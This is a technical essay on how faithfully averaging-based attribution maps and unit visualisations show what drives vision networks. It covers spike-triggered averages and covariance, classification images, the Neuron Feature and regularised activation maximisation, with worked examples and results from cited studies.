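# Faithfulness of averaging-based attribution maps in vision networks

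## What these maps are and what it means for one to be faithful

An attribution map, often called a saliency map in the literature, is a heatmap over an image that scores how much each region contributed to a neural network's output for that image. Doctors and engineers use these maps to check, for instance, whether a classifier of breast scans responds to the lesion or to something else in the picture. A related product, the unit visualisation, is a picture of what one component of a network responds to in general, rather than in a particular input image. Many methods for producing either one average over images, noisy copies of a single image, random masks, or the network's internal channels. Averages are simple to define and usually look smooth, but it is harder to establish whether they show what drives the network.

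### From pixels to activations

A convolutional network receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each neuron in the first layer takes in only a small window of the image. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses the example of a 5 × 5 pixel filter, whose window holds 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 numbers. The neuron multiplies each number by a weight set during training, adds up the products and, in most networks, replaces a negative total with zero to give its activation. The network applies the same 75 weights at every position, and the resulting grid of activations is one channel. The second layer takes the first layer's channels as its input, and this continues through the stack until the last layers combine everything into one score per class.

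In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) examined VGG-M, a network of this kind trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 channels. Channels in the first layer respond to edges of various colours and orientations, those in the second to textures, blobs and curves, and many in the deeper layers to things like dog faces, cars and flowers.

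A unit is one neuron, channel or output, treated as a function from an image to a number, called its activation. A channel has a grid of activations, so we can use their mean. When the unit is a class output, researchers often use the raw score, or logit, rather than the probability, which the network computes from the scores of all the classes. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on the image network GoogLeNet, explains that the easiest way to raise the probability of one class is often to make the other classes unlikely, which reveals little about the class of interest.

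The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect its activation. In VGG-M it grows from 7 × 7 pixels in the first layer to 139 × 139 in the fifth. The pixels inside it do not all matter equally. In a one-dimensional network of four layers where every neuron adds up two neighbouring inputs, the top neuron depends on five pixels. These have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 routes to the top, so the middle pixel counts six times as much as one at the end. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved for idealised networks that influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve. The region that matters in practice then grows with the square root of the depth, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the depth. A crop the size of the full receptive field therefore has margins that barely influence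 the unit.

The gradient of a unit at an image gives, for each pixel value, how fast the activation changes as that value changes. For example, suppose a unit has two input pixels and activation a(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂). At the image (1, 0.5), the activation is 0.5 and the gradient is (2, −3), so raising x₁ by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the activation and raising x₂ by 0.01 subtracts 0.03. At (0.5, 1), 2x₁ − 3x₂ is negative, so the activation is 0 and the gradient is 0 for both pixels. A large enough increase in x₁ would make the activation positive, but the gradient doesn't show this because it only describes the effect of small changes to the image.

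Vision transformers, the main alternative design, cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, or token. Every layer updates each token with a weighted mix of all the tokens, and the weights, called attention weights, depend on the image. Units, activations and gradients mean the same as before, but the receptive field is much less useful because a token can draw on the entire image from the first layer. Attention weights are also often used to make heatmaps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, cautions that raw attention gives only a partial view of how information flows through the network.

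### One picture per unit, or one map per image

Rafegas and colleagues visualised individual neurons in VGG-M. For each neuron, they averaged up to 100 of the image crops that excited it most, giving more weight to those that excited it more strongly. The result, which they call the Neuron Feature, describes the neuron rather than any particular image. They describe one neuron in the fourth layer as a red-mushroom neuron. Another family of methods, activation maximisation, optimises an image until the unit's activation is high, using a regulariser (a penalty or constraint) to keep the image smooth or natural.

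An attribution map concerns a network's output for one image. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of a heatmap that highlights the ears in a picture of a cat, from which a viewer concludes that the ears matter most to the network's decision. The question behind the map can still be vague. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on what such maps are for, and distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?". A furry patch that both breeds share may count towards husky without helping to distinguish a husky from a Shih Tzu.

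### One formula for many averages

Most of the averaging methods fit a single form:

map = average over samples z of weight(z) × picture(z)

The maps differ in what z ranges over, how much weight each z gets, and what picture each z contributes. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives equations for all the attribution maps in the table.

| Method | Kind of picture | Samples z | weight(z) | picture(z) |
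|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Feature | unit visualisation | image crops that excite the unit most | activation, relative to the unit's maximum | the crop |
| Mean activation | unit visualisation | images from a chosen group | equal | hidden activations, which a further step turns into an image |
| SmoothGrad | attribution map | noisy copies of one image | equal | gradient at the copy, with or without its sign |
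| Integrated Gradients | attribution map | points on a line from a blank image to the real one | equal | gradient at the point, times each pixel's total change |
| RISE | attribution map | random masks over one image | class score of the masked image | the mask |
| Grad-CAM | attribution map | channels of one layer | mean gradient of the class score over the channel | the channel's grid of activations |
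| Attention rollout | attribution map | routes from a patch up through the layers | product of the attention weights along the route | the patch where the route starts |

Some of these averages are sums in the original equations, which changes only the scale. Grad-CAM covers every channel and attention rollout covers every route, so "sample" applies only loosely to them.

An average of this form can mislead in three ways, whatever the samples are. First, opposite signs can cancel. Suppose a small increase in a pixel raises the activation by 2 units in half the samples and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average gradient is 0, the same as for a pixel with no influence. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example by Ferenc Huszár in which a neuron responds to white noise, the speckle of an untuned television. A method that looks for the neuron's "optimal" input may produce a plain grey square,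 unlike the images that excite the neuron. Averaging many noise images gives the same square, because light and dark speckles cancel at every pixel.

Averaging can also blend distinct causes of a unit's response. Suppose a unit takes two pixels as input and returns |x₁ − x₂|. It returns 1 on the images (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 0 on their average, (0.5, 0.5). Real networks contain units that respond to several different things. *Feature Visualization* documents one in GoogLeNet (layer mixed4e, unit 55) that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, and a pixel-by-pixel average of those would resemble none of them.

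The result also depends on what is averaged. If every boat in a dataset floats on water, the average crop for a boat unit will show water, whether or not water affects the unit. For attribution maps, the choice is often of a baseline, the content (such as black, blur or noise) that stands for "nothing there" when a method removes part of an image. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the unit x₁x₂ at the image (1, 1), where the gradient at any point is (x₂, x₁). With the baseline (0, 0), the gradient averages (½, ½) along the straight line to (1, 1), and both pixels change by 1, so each gets half the credit. With the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so the same method gives (0, 1). Both answers are correct for their own baseline, even though the unit and the image are the same.

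No baseline is neutral. In a photograph of a crow, for example, black pixels can depict the bird. An image with a black rectangle in it may also be out of distribution (unlike the training images), and the network's output for it may mean little. When Poolpol and colleagues covered patches of a scan with a value darker than any in their test images, most heatmaps scored about the same as a random ranking of patches, which they attribute to out-of-distribution artefacts. When they left the pixels unchanged and blocked the same patches inside the transformer's attention computation, the heatmaps' scores differed clearly from the random ranking's and from each other.

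### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what changes the unit's activation. Poolpol and colleagues take this to mean that an attribution map should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Plausibility is the degree to which a map looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who believes such an explanation shows how a model predicted reoffending.

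The breast MRI study shows that maps can agree on the lesion without being equally faithful. In malignant cases, most of the class-specific heatmaps fell on the lesion, as a radiologist would hope. The researchers then blocked patches in order of their heatmap score and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A lower area means the map ranked influential patches first. Averaged over the classes, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and HiResCAM 0.417, against 0.512 for a random order. The classifier was right on only 57% of test scans, so the ranking may not carry over to a better one. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a similar result for networks trained with guidance on their explanations. In a controlled test with a shortcut to the right answer, networks with more plausible maps did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut.

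Leavitt and Morcos point out that gradient-based methods naturally emphasise edges, which catch the human eye, so the maps tend to look plausible regardless of what the network computes.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because anyone who understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Human annotations do not help either. A box drawn around a dog records where the dog is, but if the network relies on the snow behind it, the faithful map lies outside the box. Better user performance with an explanation does not show that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, trust the right answers more often and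 perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

Anyone with a trained network's weights can compute every activation, but the weights don't include a number for how much an image region mattered. Measuring that requires a comparison with a baseline image from which the region is absent, and somebody has to decide what counts as absent. Even the simple unit x₁x₂ yields attributions of (½, ½) or (0, 1) depending on the baseline. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the use of heatmaps as faithful explanations assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently. The unit x₁x₂ violates this assumption because the effect of each pixel equals the value of the other, and there is little reason to expect a deep network to be free of such interactions.

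Researchers therefore test maps by proxy, either by deleting pixels and measuring the output or by building a task where they know beforehand what the network must rely on. These proxies rest on their own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that, for language models, different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and calls their validation an open problem. The two ways of blocking patches in the MRI study suggest that vision has the same problem.

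Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means someone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems the right standard for averages, since averaging discards information. The question for each method in the table is how far its map shows what drives the network, and what evidence supports this besides the map looking convincing.

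## Averaging the images that excite a unit

Neuroscientists averaged the stimuli that excite a neuron long before anyone did the same for an artificial network. In the standard experiment they show an animal a fast sequence of random patterns, note each time the neuron fires (a spike), and average the patterns that came just before the spikes. If xᵢ is the i-th pattern and yᵢ the number of spikes that followed it, the spike-triggered average, or STA, is

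STA = Σ yᵢxᵢ / Σ yᵢ

The patterns should average to zero, so experimenters subtract their mean where necessary. In an artificial network, the activation replaces the spike count. The Neuron Feature of Rafegas and colleagues uses nearly the same formula, with photographs instead of noise. Noise is easier to start with because we can work out exactly what the average estimates, and most of the problems with photographs already occur with noise in a simpler form.

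### What an average of noise recovers

The STA points along a unit's filter if two conditions hold. First, the unit's activation depends on the image only through one weighted sum of its pixels, k·x. The vector of weights, k, is the filter, and a faithful picture of the unit would show it. Second, the noise is spherically symmetric, meaning that any two images of the same length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values) are equally likely. Each image is the sum of a part along k and a remainder r at right angles to k. Replacing r with −r changes neither the length nor the weighted sum, so the new image is equally likely and produces the same activation. The remainders therefore cancel in the average, leaving only the part along k.

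Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, simulated a case without spherical symmetry, in which each stimulus lit only one pixel. The STA was biased towards a single pixel, and more data did not correct the bias. A two-pixel example shows why. Suppose a unit has the filter (2, 1) and fires only when 2x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, and the stimuli are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Only (1, 0) makes the unit fire, so the STA is (1, 0), which gives the second pixel no weight even though its filter weight is half that of the first.

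Gaussian white noise, in which each pixel's value is drawn independently from the same bell curve, is spherically symmetric. Researchers still rely on this property. For example, *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) uses the STA with Gaussian white noise to characterise H1, a fly neuron that responds to visual motion.

With Gaussian noise we can also say what the average estimates when the unit has no single filter, which is the normal situation deep in a network. Start with one pixel x that has mean 0 and variance σ², and let p(x) be its bell curve. The slope of the curve is p′(x) = −x p(x)/σ², so x p(x) = −σ² p′(x). If f is the activation and E stands for the average over the noise, integration by parts gives

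E[x f(x)] = ∫ x f(x) p(x) dx = −σ² ∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = σ² ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = σ² E[f′(x)]

The boundary term drops out because p(x) shrinks much faster than an activation can grow. With many independent pixels the argument holds for each in turn, so

E[x f(x)] = σ² E[∇f(x)]

where ∇f is the gradient. Statisticians know this as Stein's lemma. It means that the activation-weighted average of noise images equals the average gradient over those images, times the variance, and that an experimenter can obtain it without access to any gradients.

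In a two-pixel example, x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussian noise (variance 1), and the unit is f = relu(x₁), which returns x₁ when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. Only images with positive x₁ contribute, so E[x₁f] is half of E[x₁²], or ½. E[x₂f] is 0 because x₂ is independent of f. The average, (½, 0), points in the right direction, along x₁. The average gradient is also (½, 0), because the gradient is (1, 0) on half the images and (0, 0) on the other half.

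Now let f = |x₁|. The gradient is (1, 0) on half the images and (−1, 0) on the other half, so the average is (0, 0) and the picture is blank, even though the unit depends only on the first pixel.

The identity also means we are averaging gradients at noise images. These are out of distribution for a vision network, so even a correct estimate of the average gradient may be of little interest.

### Using the covariance when the average is zero

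The images that excite |x₁| do differ from the rest, but in their spread. Values of x₁ near 0 hardly excite the unit, while values far from 0 on either side excite it strongly. The spike-triggered covariance, or STC, measures this spread:

STC = Σ yᵢ(xᵢ − STA)(xᵢ − STA)ᵀ / Σ yᵢ

This is a matrix with one row and one column per pixel. In the example, the STA is zero and the diagonal entry for the first pixel is E[|x₁|³] / E[|x₁|] = 1.596 / 0.798 = 2. The diagonal entry for the second pixel is 1, as in the original noise, and the off-diagonal entries are 0. The eigenvectors of the matrix give the directions in which the variance differs most from that of the noise, here (1, 0). Directions with reduced variance also matter, because they often belong to features that suppress the response. Where the STA is zero, applying the Gaussian identity twice shows that the change in the covariance is proportional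 to the average second derivative of f, so the covariance can detect curvature even when the average slope is zero.

Complex cells, a common type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, behave much like |x₁|. They respond to a bar whether it is light on dark or dark on light. The standard model squares the outputs of two filters and adds them. Schwartz and colleagues simulated such a cell with 48 pixels and 50,000 random stimuli, which produced 4,298 spikes. The STA had no structure, but two of the STC's eigenvalues stood well above the rest, and their eigenvectors spanned the same plane as the two filters. Dehghani (2026) reports in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* that, for a simulated unit with one filter, the STA had a correlation of 0.990 with the true filter. For a simulated complex cell, the STA's correlation was 0.061 and the STC's was 0.989.

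The same thing happens in animals. *Isolation of Relevant Visual Features from Random Stimuli for Cortical Complex Cells* (Touryan, Lau and Dan, 2002) used the correlations between exciting stimuli to find features for complex cells in cats. *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* (Rust, Schwartz and colleagues, 2005) analysed 41 complex cells and 18 simple cells in macaques. One typical complex cell had a weak STA, but the STC revealed seven excitatory and seven suppressive filters. More surprisingly, every simple cell had one to three excitatory filters in addition to the STA, whereas the textbook model has only one filter in total. Even a clear STA can therefore be an incomplete account of the neuron.

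Rust and colleagues also tested some of the extra filters by playing them back to the neuron as movies. For one complex cell, the standard model predicted a weak response to the sixth filter, but the neuron responded strongly, as the larger model had predicted. This result is better evidence of faithfulness than the filter's appearance, because the larger model's prediction could have been wrong.

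Covariance analysis requires Gaussian noise, a stricter condition than spherical symmetry. Schwartz and colleagues show that stimuli with only two brightness levels can produce filters the unit doesn't have. When a unit has several filters, the analysis recovers the space they span but not the individual filters, so the pictures show one of many equivalent sets. The covariance matrix also grows quickly with image size. A 28 × 28 digit has 784 pixels and about 308,000 distinct covariances, while a crop for a fifth-layer neuron in VGG-M has about 1.7 billion.

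### Classification images of artificial networks

Psychologists use a version of the STA, called the classification image, to study people. They add noise to one of two signals and ask the observer which signal it was. For each signal, they average the noise on trials where the observer answered "2" and subtract the average on trials where the observer answered "1". Both sets of trials contain the same signal, so the difference shows the noise that pushed the observer towards an answer. Researchers still use this method to study human vision and the brain. *Time^2* (2026) describes experiments that vary the noise over time as well as across the image, and notes that experimenters can sample any feature space this way, including spatial frequencies or the features of a deep network.

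Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the method to artificial classifiers. They fed pure noise to a network and averaged the images that it assigned to each class. Each average is an STA for a unit that returns 1 when the network's answer is that class and 0 otherwise. They then used these maps as templates, assigning each test image to the class whose map had the largest dot product with it.

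The first network was a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 99.2% accuracy. The maps for 0 to 7 began to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images and were easy to recognise after 1 million. The network assigned most of the noise to the digit 8. When Borji and Lin fed the ten maps back into the network, it classified nine correctly and misclassified the map for 8 as a 2.

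They also tried structured noise. To make it, they described the training images with Gabor wavelets (small striped patches), kept the main directions of variation, and drew random combinations of these. The table gives the accuracy of the templates.

| Dataset | Chance | Templates from white noise | Templates from structured noise | Mean training images as templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10% | 25.8% | 35.5% | 63.1% |
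| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10% | not given | 41.21% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10% | 23.71% | 21.67% | 28.69% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes, best network) | 0.1% | not given | 0.18% | not given |

The templates clearly carry some information about the classes. But on CIFAR-10, the white-noise maps didn't resemble the target classes at all, and Borji and Lin suggest this may be because CIFAR-10 objects are less well aligned than digits and clothes. The ImageNet result amounts to about 90 correct answers out of 50,000, compared with 50 from guessing. The best network there, ResNet152, never assigned a noise image to 564 of the 1,000 classes, and GoogLeNet put all 1 million images into one class. The set-up was also unfavourable because the networks expected 224 × 224 images and received 32 × 32 ones. Even an equal split would have left each class with 1,000 noise images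 to estimate a template that varies in 1,800 directions. Uneven splits also affect the smaller datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, one class received 484,047 of the structured noise images and another received 3.

Structured noise made the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST maps look more like their targets, but it's hard to know how much of that is due to the network. The noise contains structure from the training images and isn't spherically symmetric, which alone can make an average of it look natural. Borji and Lin also tried noise from a briefly trained image generator, and then needed only about 100 samples to get recognisable digits.

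The most instructive comparison is with logistic regression, which computes each class score as one weighted sum and so is close to the case for which the theory of the STA was made. Its maps did not resemble digits, yet as templates they reached 47.6% on MNIST, well above the 25.8% of the convolutional network's recognisable maps. Borji and Lin take the recognisable maps as a hint that convolutional networks extract features in the way human vision does. I'd put little weight on that, given that the maps which looked worse did the job better. (Template accuracy isn't a direct measure of faithfulness either, as it tests a map on real digits without asking what the network does with them.)

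Adding the maps to real digits comes closer to testing the network itself. When an image was 20% digit and 80% map, the network chose the map's class 21% of the time, about twice the chance rate. The mean training image, added at the same strength, succeeded 99% of the time. The maps shift the network's output toward the intended class, but they evidently leave out much of what the network responds to.

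Borji and Lin also built a case where they knew what the network relied on. They put a small x-shaped patch in the top-left corner of half the zeros in the training set and labelled those zeros as ones. The trained network then classified any zero with the patch as a one, and the classification images showed strong values where the patch had been. The average gradient over the training images showed only a faint trace there. This is good evidence that averaging images can reveal what drives a network, but the case is about as favourable as possible. The patch always has the same position, shape and brightness, so averaging doesn't cancel it out.

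For single neurons, Borji and Lin averaged 1 million random patterns, weighted by the neuron's activation. They report that the first-layer averages matched the trained weights exactly. Theory predicts this match because a first-layer neuron has a single filter. The averages for deeper layers were edge-like patterns, but there are no known weights over pixels to compare them with. Some neurons in the CIFAR-10 network yielded nothing until Borji and Lin replaced the network's activation function with a smoother one that can also be negative, so those averages come from an altered network.

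### The Neuron Feature

Photographs avoid the difficulty that noise barely excites the deeper layers. Rafegas and colleagues start by running a neuron over the images in a large dataset, recording its activations, and cropping each image to the neuron's receptive field. They keep the crops whose activation is at least 70% of the neuron's maximum, up to a limit of 100. The Neuron Feature is then

NF = (1/N) Σ wⱼIⱼ, with wⱼ = aⱼ / a_max

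where Iⱼ is the j-th crop, aⱼ its activation, a_max the largest activation for any image, and N the number of crops. Suppose three crops have activations of 10, 8 and 7, and a certain pixel has the values 200, 100 and 0 in them. The weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.7, so the pixel becomes (200 + 80 + 0)/3 ≈ 93, where a plain mean would give 100. The 70% threshold keeps every weight between 0.7 and 1, which makes the Neuron Feature nearly a plain mean of the top crops. It differs from the STA in that nobody subtracts the mean of all crops. If photographs in general tend to be brighter at the top, the picture will be too, whatever the neuron does.

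Rafegas and colleagues derive a colour selectivity index from the picture. They find the main direction along which its pixel colours vary and measure the angle between that direction and the grey axis, which runs from black to white. Dividing the angle by 90 degrees gives an index from 0 for a grey picture to 1 for variation purely in colour. In VGG-M, they counted about 40% of the neurons in the first layer as colour selective, 30% in the second, and around 20% in the deeper layers. Removing colour from the test images raised the network's error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%, which is independent evidence that colour matters to it.

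The colour index is less reliable for a single neuron. If the crops that excite the neuron vary in colour, they average to grey and the neuron gets a low score. That is the intended result if the index is meant to show whether the neuron prefers one particular colour. But a neuron that responds to any strong colour, and not to grey, would get the same low score as one that ignores colour, just as the inputs that excite a unit computing |x₁| average to zero.

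Their class selectivity index uses the crops' labels, not the averaged picture. If the N crops come from M different classes, the index is (N − M)/(N − 1). It is 1 when all 100 crops belong to one class and 0 when they all belong to different ones. With 40 classes it is 60/99, or about 0.61. More than half of the neurons in the fifth layer score above 0.6, compared with none in the shallow layers, and about 20% of the fifth-layer neurons have crops from fewer than 20 classes. The index depends on how finely the dataset divides subjects into classes. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, so a neuron that responds to dogs in general can score lower than one that responds to ladybirds, even though each responds to a single subject. Rafegas and colleagues therefore also display the broader categories that the crops share.

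### Whether blur says anything about the neuron

Many Neuron Features are sharp enough to recognise, but some are blurred, and Rafegas and colleagues find that the blur increases with the variety of the crops. They speculate that a sharp picture might indicate a neuron that stands for one specific thing, while a blurred picture might indicate a neuron that contributes to a code spread over many neurons.

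A blurry average shows that a pixel-by-pixel mean summarizes the crops poorly. It is harder to draw a conclusion about the neuron, because quite different neurons would produce the same blur. One might respond to both cats and cars. Another might respond only to dog faces, but in any position and from any angle, so that eyes, noses and ears land on different pixels in each crop. This second neuron is highly specific, and its tolerance for position and angle helps make it useful for recognition.

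A blended average does not always look blurred. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a unit that sums the responses of four filters, each tuned to a different orientation. The STA showed a neat round centre with a contrasting surround, and had no orientation. Anyone who saw only this image would mistake the unit for a different but plausible kind.

A pixel that varies a lot among the top crops, and so looks blurred in their average, can still matter to the unit. For example, in the images that most excite a unit that computes |x₁|, the pixel x₁ has large values of both signs, so it varies more than x₂ does, even though x₁ is the only pixel that matters. Often, though, pixels that vary a lot don't matter, particularly in the margins of the receptive field, where pixels have little influence.

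So I think a blurry average is a reason to distrust the picture, but not enough to draw conclusions about the neuron. A quick check is to feed the average back into the network, as Borji and Lin did with their digit maps. If the activation is far below those of the crops, the average has lost something the neuron needs. A high activation is less conclusive, because the neuron may also respond to things that the average leaves out. Another option is to sort the crops into groups of similar images and average each group. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) lists this among the ways to find starting images for an optimiser. Grouping can separate cats from cars, but a group of dog faces at different angles will still blur.

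### Things that appear together

A sharp average can still show things that only accompany what the unit responds to, like the water around the boats. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit excited by a picture of a bird on a branch. The unit could be responding to the bird or the branch.

In the Gaussian example, let f = relu(x₁) as before, but give the two pixels a correlation of 0.8, so that x₂ equals 0.8x₁ plus independent noise. Then E[x₁f] is still ½, but E[x₂f] is 0.8 × ½ = 0.4. The average is (0.5, 0.4), so the second pixel looks almost as important as the first although it has no effect on the unit. Neuroscientists correct for this by multiplying the average by the inverse of the pixels' covariance matrix, which here gives (0.5, 0). The correction is exact for correlated Gaussian noise, but photographs are not Gaussian, so some bias can remain. If x₂ always equalled x₁,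 the matrix would have no inverse, and we could not tell from the data which pixel affects the unit.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a captioning network for which a branch was enough to produce a caption about a bird. When they optimised images to produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches and trees with no birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph that the network had captioned correctly, and the caption still mentioned a bird. This single edited image showed that the caption didn't depend on the bird. An average of the photographs that lead to this caption would presumably have included birds, since most such photographs do, and would have wrongly suggested that the network was responding to them.

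Colour raises the same problem across a whole dataset. Rafegas and colleagues found that the colours their neurons prefer match the colour biases of ImageNet. The network may well have learned those preferences in training, but the crops also came from ImageNet, so they would be biased towards its common colours even if the neurons did not prefer them.

Using only the top-ranked crops narrows the evidence further. One hundred crops are less than 0.01% of VGG-M's training images. Nguyen and colleagues report that people often look at only the top nine images, which may show just one of several kinds of thing that excite the unit. The 70% threshold can have the same effect. If a neuron's activation reaches 10 for cats but never exceeds 6 for cars, the average will include no cars and may be a sharp picture of a cat, even though cars raise the activation well above zero. People who are asked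 to predict a unit's responses from its top images lack the same evidence.

The top crops also contain no information about what lowers the activation. Rust and colleagues found suppressive filters in 41 of their 59 cells, and in those cells suppression cut the response to the strongest excitatory stimulus by 63% on average. They found these filters by comparing the stimuli that led to spikes with the full set of stimuli. The Neuron Feature involves no such comparison, so suppressive features of an artificial neuron would not appear in it.

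Computing a separate average for each context can recover some of what a single average leaves out. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* does this for the fly neuron H1 by computing the relation between motion and spikes separately for different values of other variables. For an artificial unit, one could separately average images of birds on branches, birds in flight and bare branches, and record the activation that each group produces. This requires a dataset that contains all three groups, and someone must first suspect that the branch affects the unit.

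## Reconstructing a unit's preferred image with a regulariser

Activation maximisation depends less on what a dataset happens to contain, because it builds a new image instead of collecting existing ones. If a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, the method looks for

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here R is the regulariser's penalty and λ sets its strength. Nguyen and colleagues credit the method to Erhan, Bengio and others, and describe the usual way of solving it, gradient ascent. Start from random noise, compute how the activation and the penalty change with each pixel, move the image a small step ε in the direction that improves the total, and repeat:

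x ← x + ε(∇a(x) − λ∇R(x))

Training a network uses much the same loop, except that training changes the weights, while here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

The unit |x₁| again serves as an example, with the penalty ½(x₁² + x₂²), λ = 1 and a starting image of (0.2, 0.6). The gradient of the activation is (1, 0) and that of the penalty is (0.2, 0.6), so the image moves in the direction (0.8, −0.6). With ε = 0.5, it moves to (0.6, 0.3), then to (0.8, 0.15), and converges to (1, 0). From (−0.2, 0.6), the same procedure leads to (−1, 0). An average of noise gives (0, 0) for this unit, which is a blank image. Activation maximisation finds one of the two patterns that excite the unit, but a single run doesn't show that the other exists.

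### Why the picture is noise without a regulariser

Without the penalty, x₁ in this example would grow without bound. Real networks can have the same problem. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) points out that in a network without normalisation layers, widening the range of pixel values increases the activations correspondingly.

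Even when pixel values stay within bounds, the result usually looks like noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a version of the AlexNet classifier labels "bell pepper" but that no person would recognise as anything. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) write in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that the gradient often has large components at high spatial frequencies (rapid changes from one pixel to the next), whereas photographs consist mostly of low frequencies.

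Tiny changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in activation. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. If the gradient for each has size 0.001 per brightness level, on a scale of 0 to 255, then moving every value by one level in the direction of its gradient's sign raises the activation by about 150. Neighbouring pixels can move in different directions, so the total change can look like faint static.

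These noisy images are faithful in the sense that the network really does respond to them. Mahendran and Vedaldi justify excluding them by arguing that people use networks on natural images, so there is comparatively little interest in how networks respond to other images. That is reasonable, but it means that we see only some of the many images that excite the unit, and the regulariser determines which ones.

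### What each regulariser forces on the picture

An L2 penalty, like the one in the example, limits the sum of the squared pixel values. In *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition*, Paria, Santara and colleagues (2016) give the exact solution for a first-layer unit with weights w. The image w/‖w‖ excites the unit most among images whose L2 norm is 1. For the filter (2, 1), this is about (0.89, 0.45), which points the same way as the average of spherically symmetric noise, so the two approaches agree for a unit with a single filter. Mahendran and Vedaldi use the sixth power instead of the square. Doubling a pixel's value then multiplies its penalty by 64, which makes extreme values rare, but neither penalty makes the image smooth.

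Total variation does, by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2)

Suppose the brightness along a row has to rise from 0 to 4. With β = 1, the penalty is 4 whether the rise is one jump of 4 or four steps of 1. With β = 2, the penalty is 16 for the jump but still 4 for the four steps, so optimisation favours a gradual ramp over an edge. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 produced isolated spikes in their images and that β = 2 removed them but washed out the edges. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, object that smoothing suppresses genuine fine detail. If a unit responds to sharp edges, a smoothed image understates them.

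Jitter regularises the image indirectly, by shifting it a few pixels at random before each step. This amounts to maximising the activation averaged over many shifts. It suppresses noise that activates the unit only when lined up exactly with the network's grid, so larger, crisper shapes appear. Random rotation and rescaling extend the same idea. Fel and colleagues report that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and that for modern designs no number of them is enough.

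Another approach uses the Fourier transform to describe the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). *Feature Visualization* optimises the waves instead of the pixels and amplifies the low frequencies. The amplification is important because the Fourier transform alone only rotates the space of images, so plain gradient ascent would take the same path in rotated coordinates.

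Fel and colleagues found that this method's images for a vision transformer still had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, a problem they had not seen with older networks such as VGG. This makes it harder to compare designs. Zhu and Cangelosi, who also optimise in Fourier coordinates, got repeated ladybirds or butterflies from MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and more diffuse images from a transformer. They attribute the difference to the transformer's global attention, but some of it could come from a regulariser that suits one design better than the other.

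Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the L2 norm, so the method needs no penalty or λ. Its only transformations are random crops and added noise. However, MACO can't produce plain stripes of a single width, even if a unit might respond best to them, because each of its pictures must contain every frequency in the usual amount.

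In an ablation study on one transformer, Fel and colleagues found that removing the crops and the noise raised the average class score from 5.05 to 11.7 but moved the pictures further from real images of the class. They also tested whether six other classifiers recognised the pictures. DenseNet recognised 84% of MACO's pictures for the transformer, against 32% for the older Fourier method. This shows that the pictures contain features typical of the class, but it's weaker evidence about the transformer itself, because a faithful picture of a quirk peculiar to that network would do badly on this test. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a network's spurious features may require images that depart from the natural spectrum, and that these would score lower.

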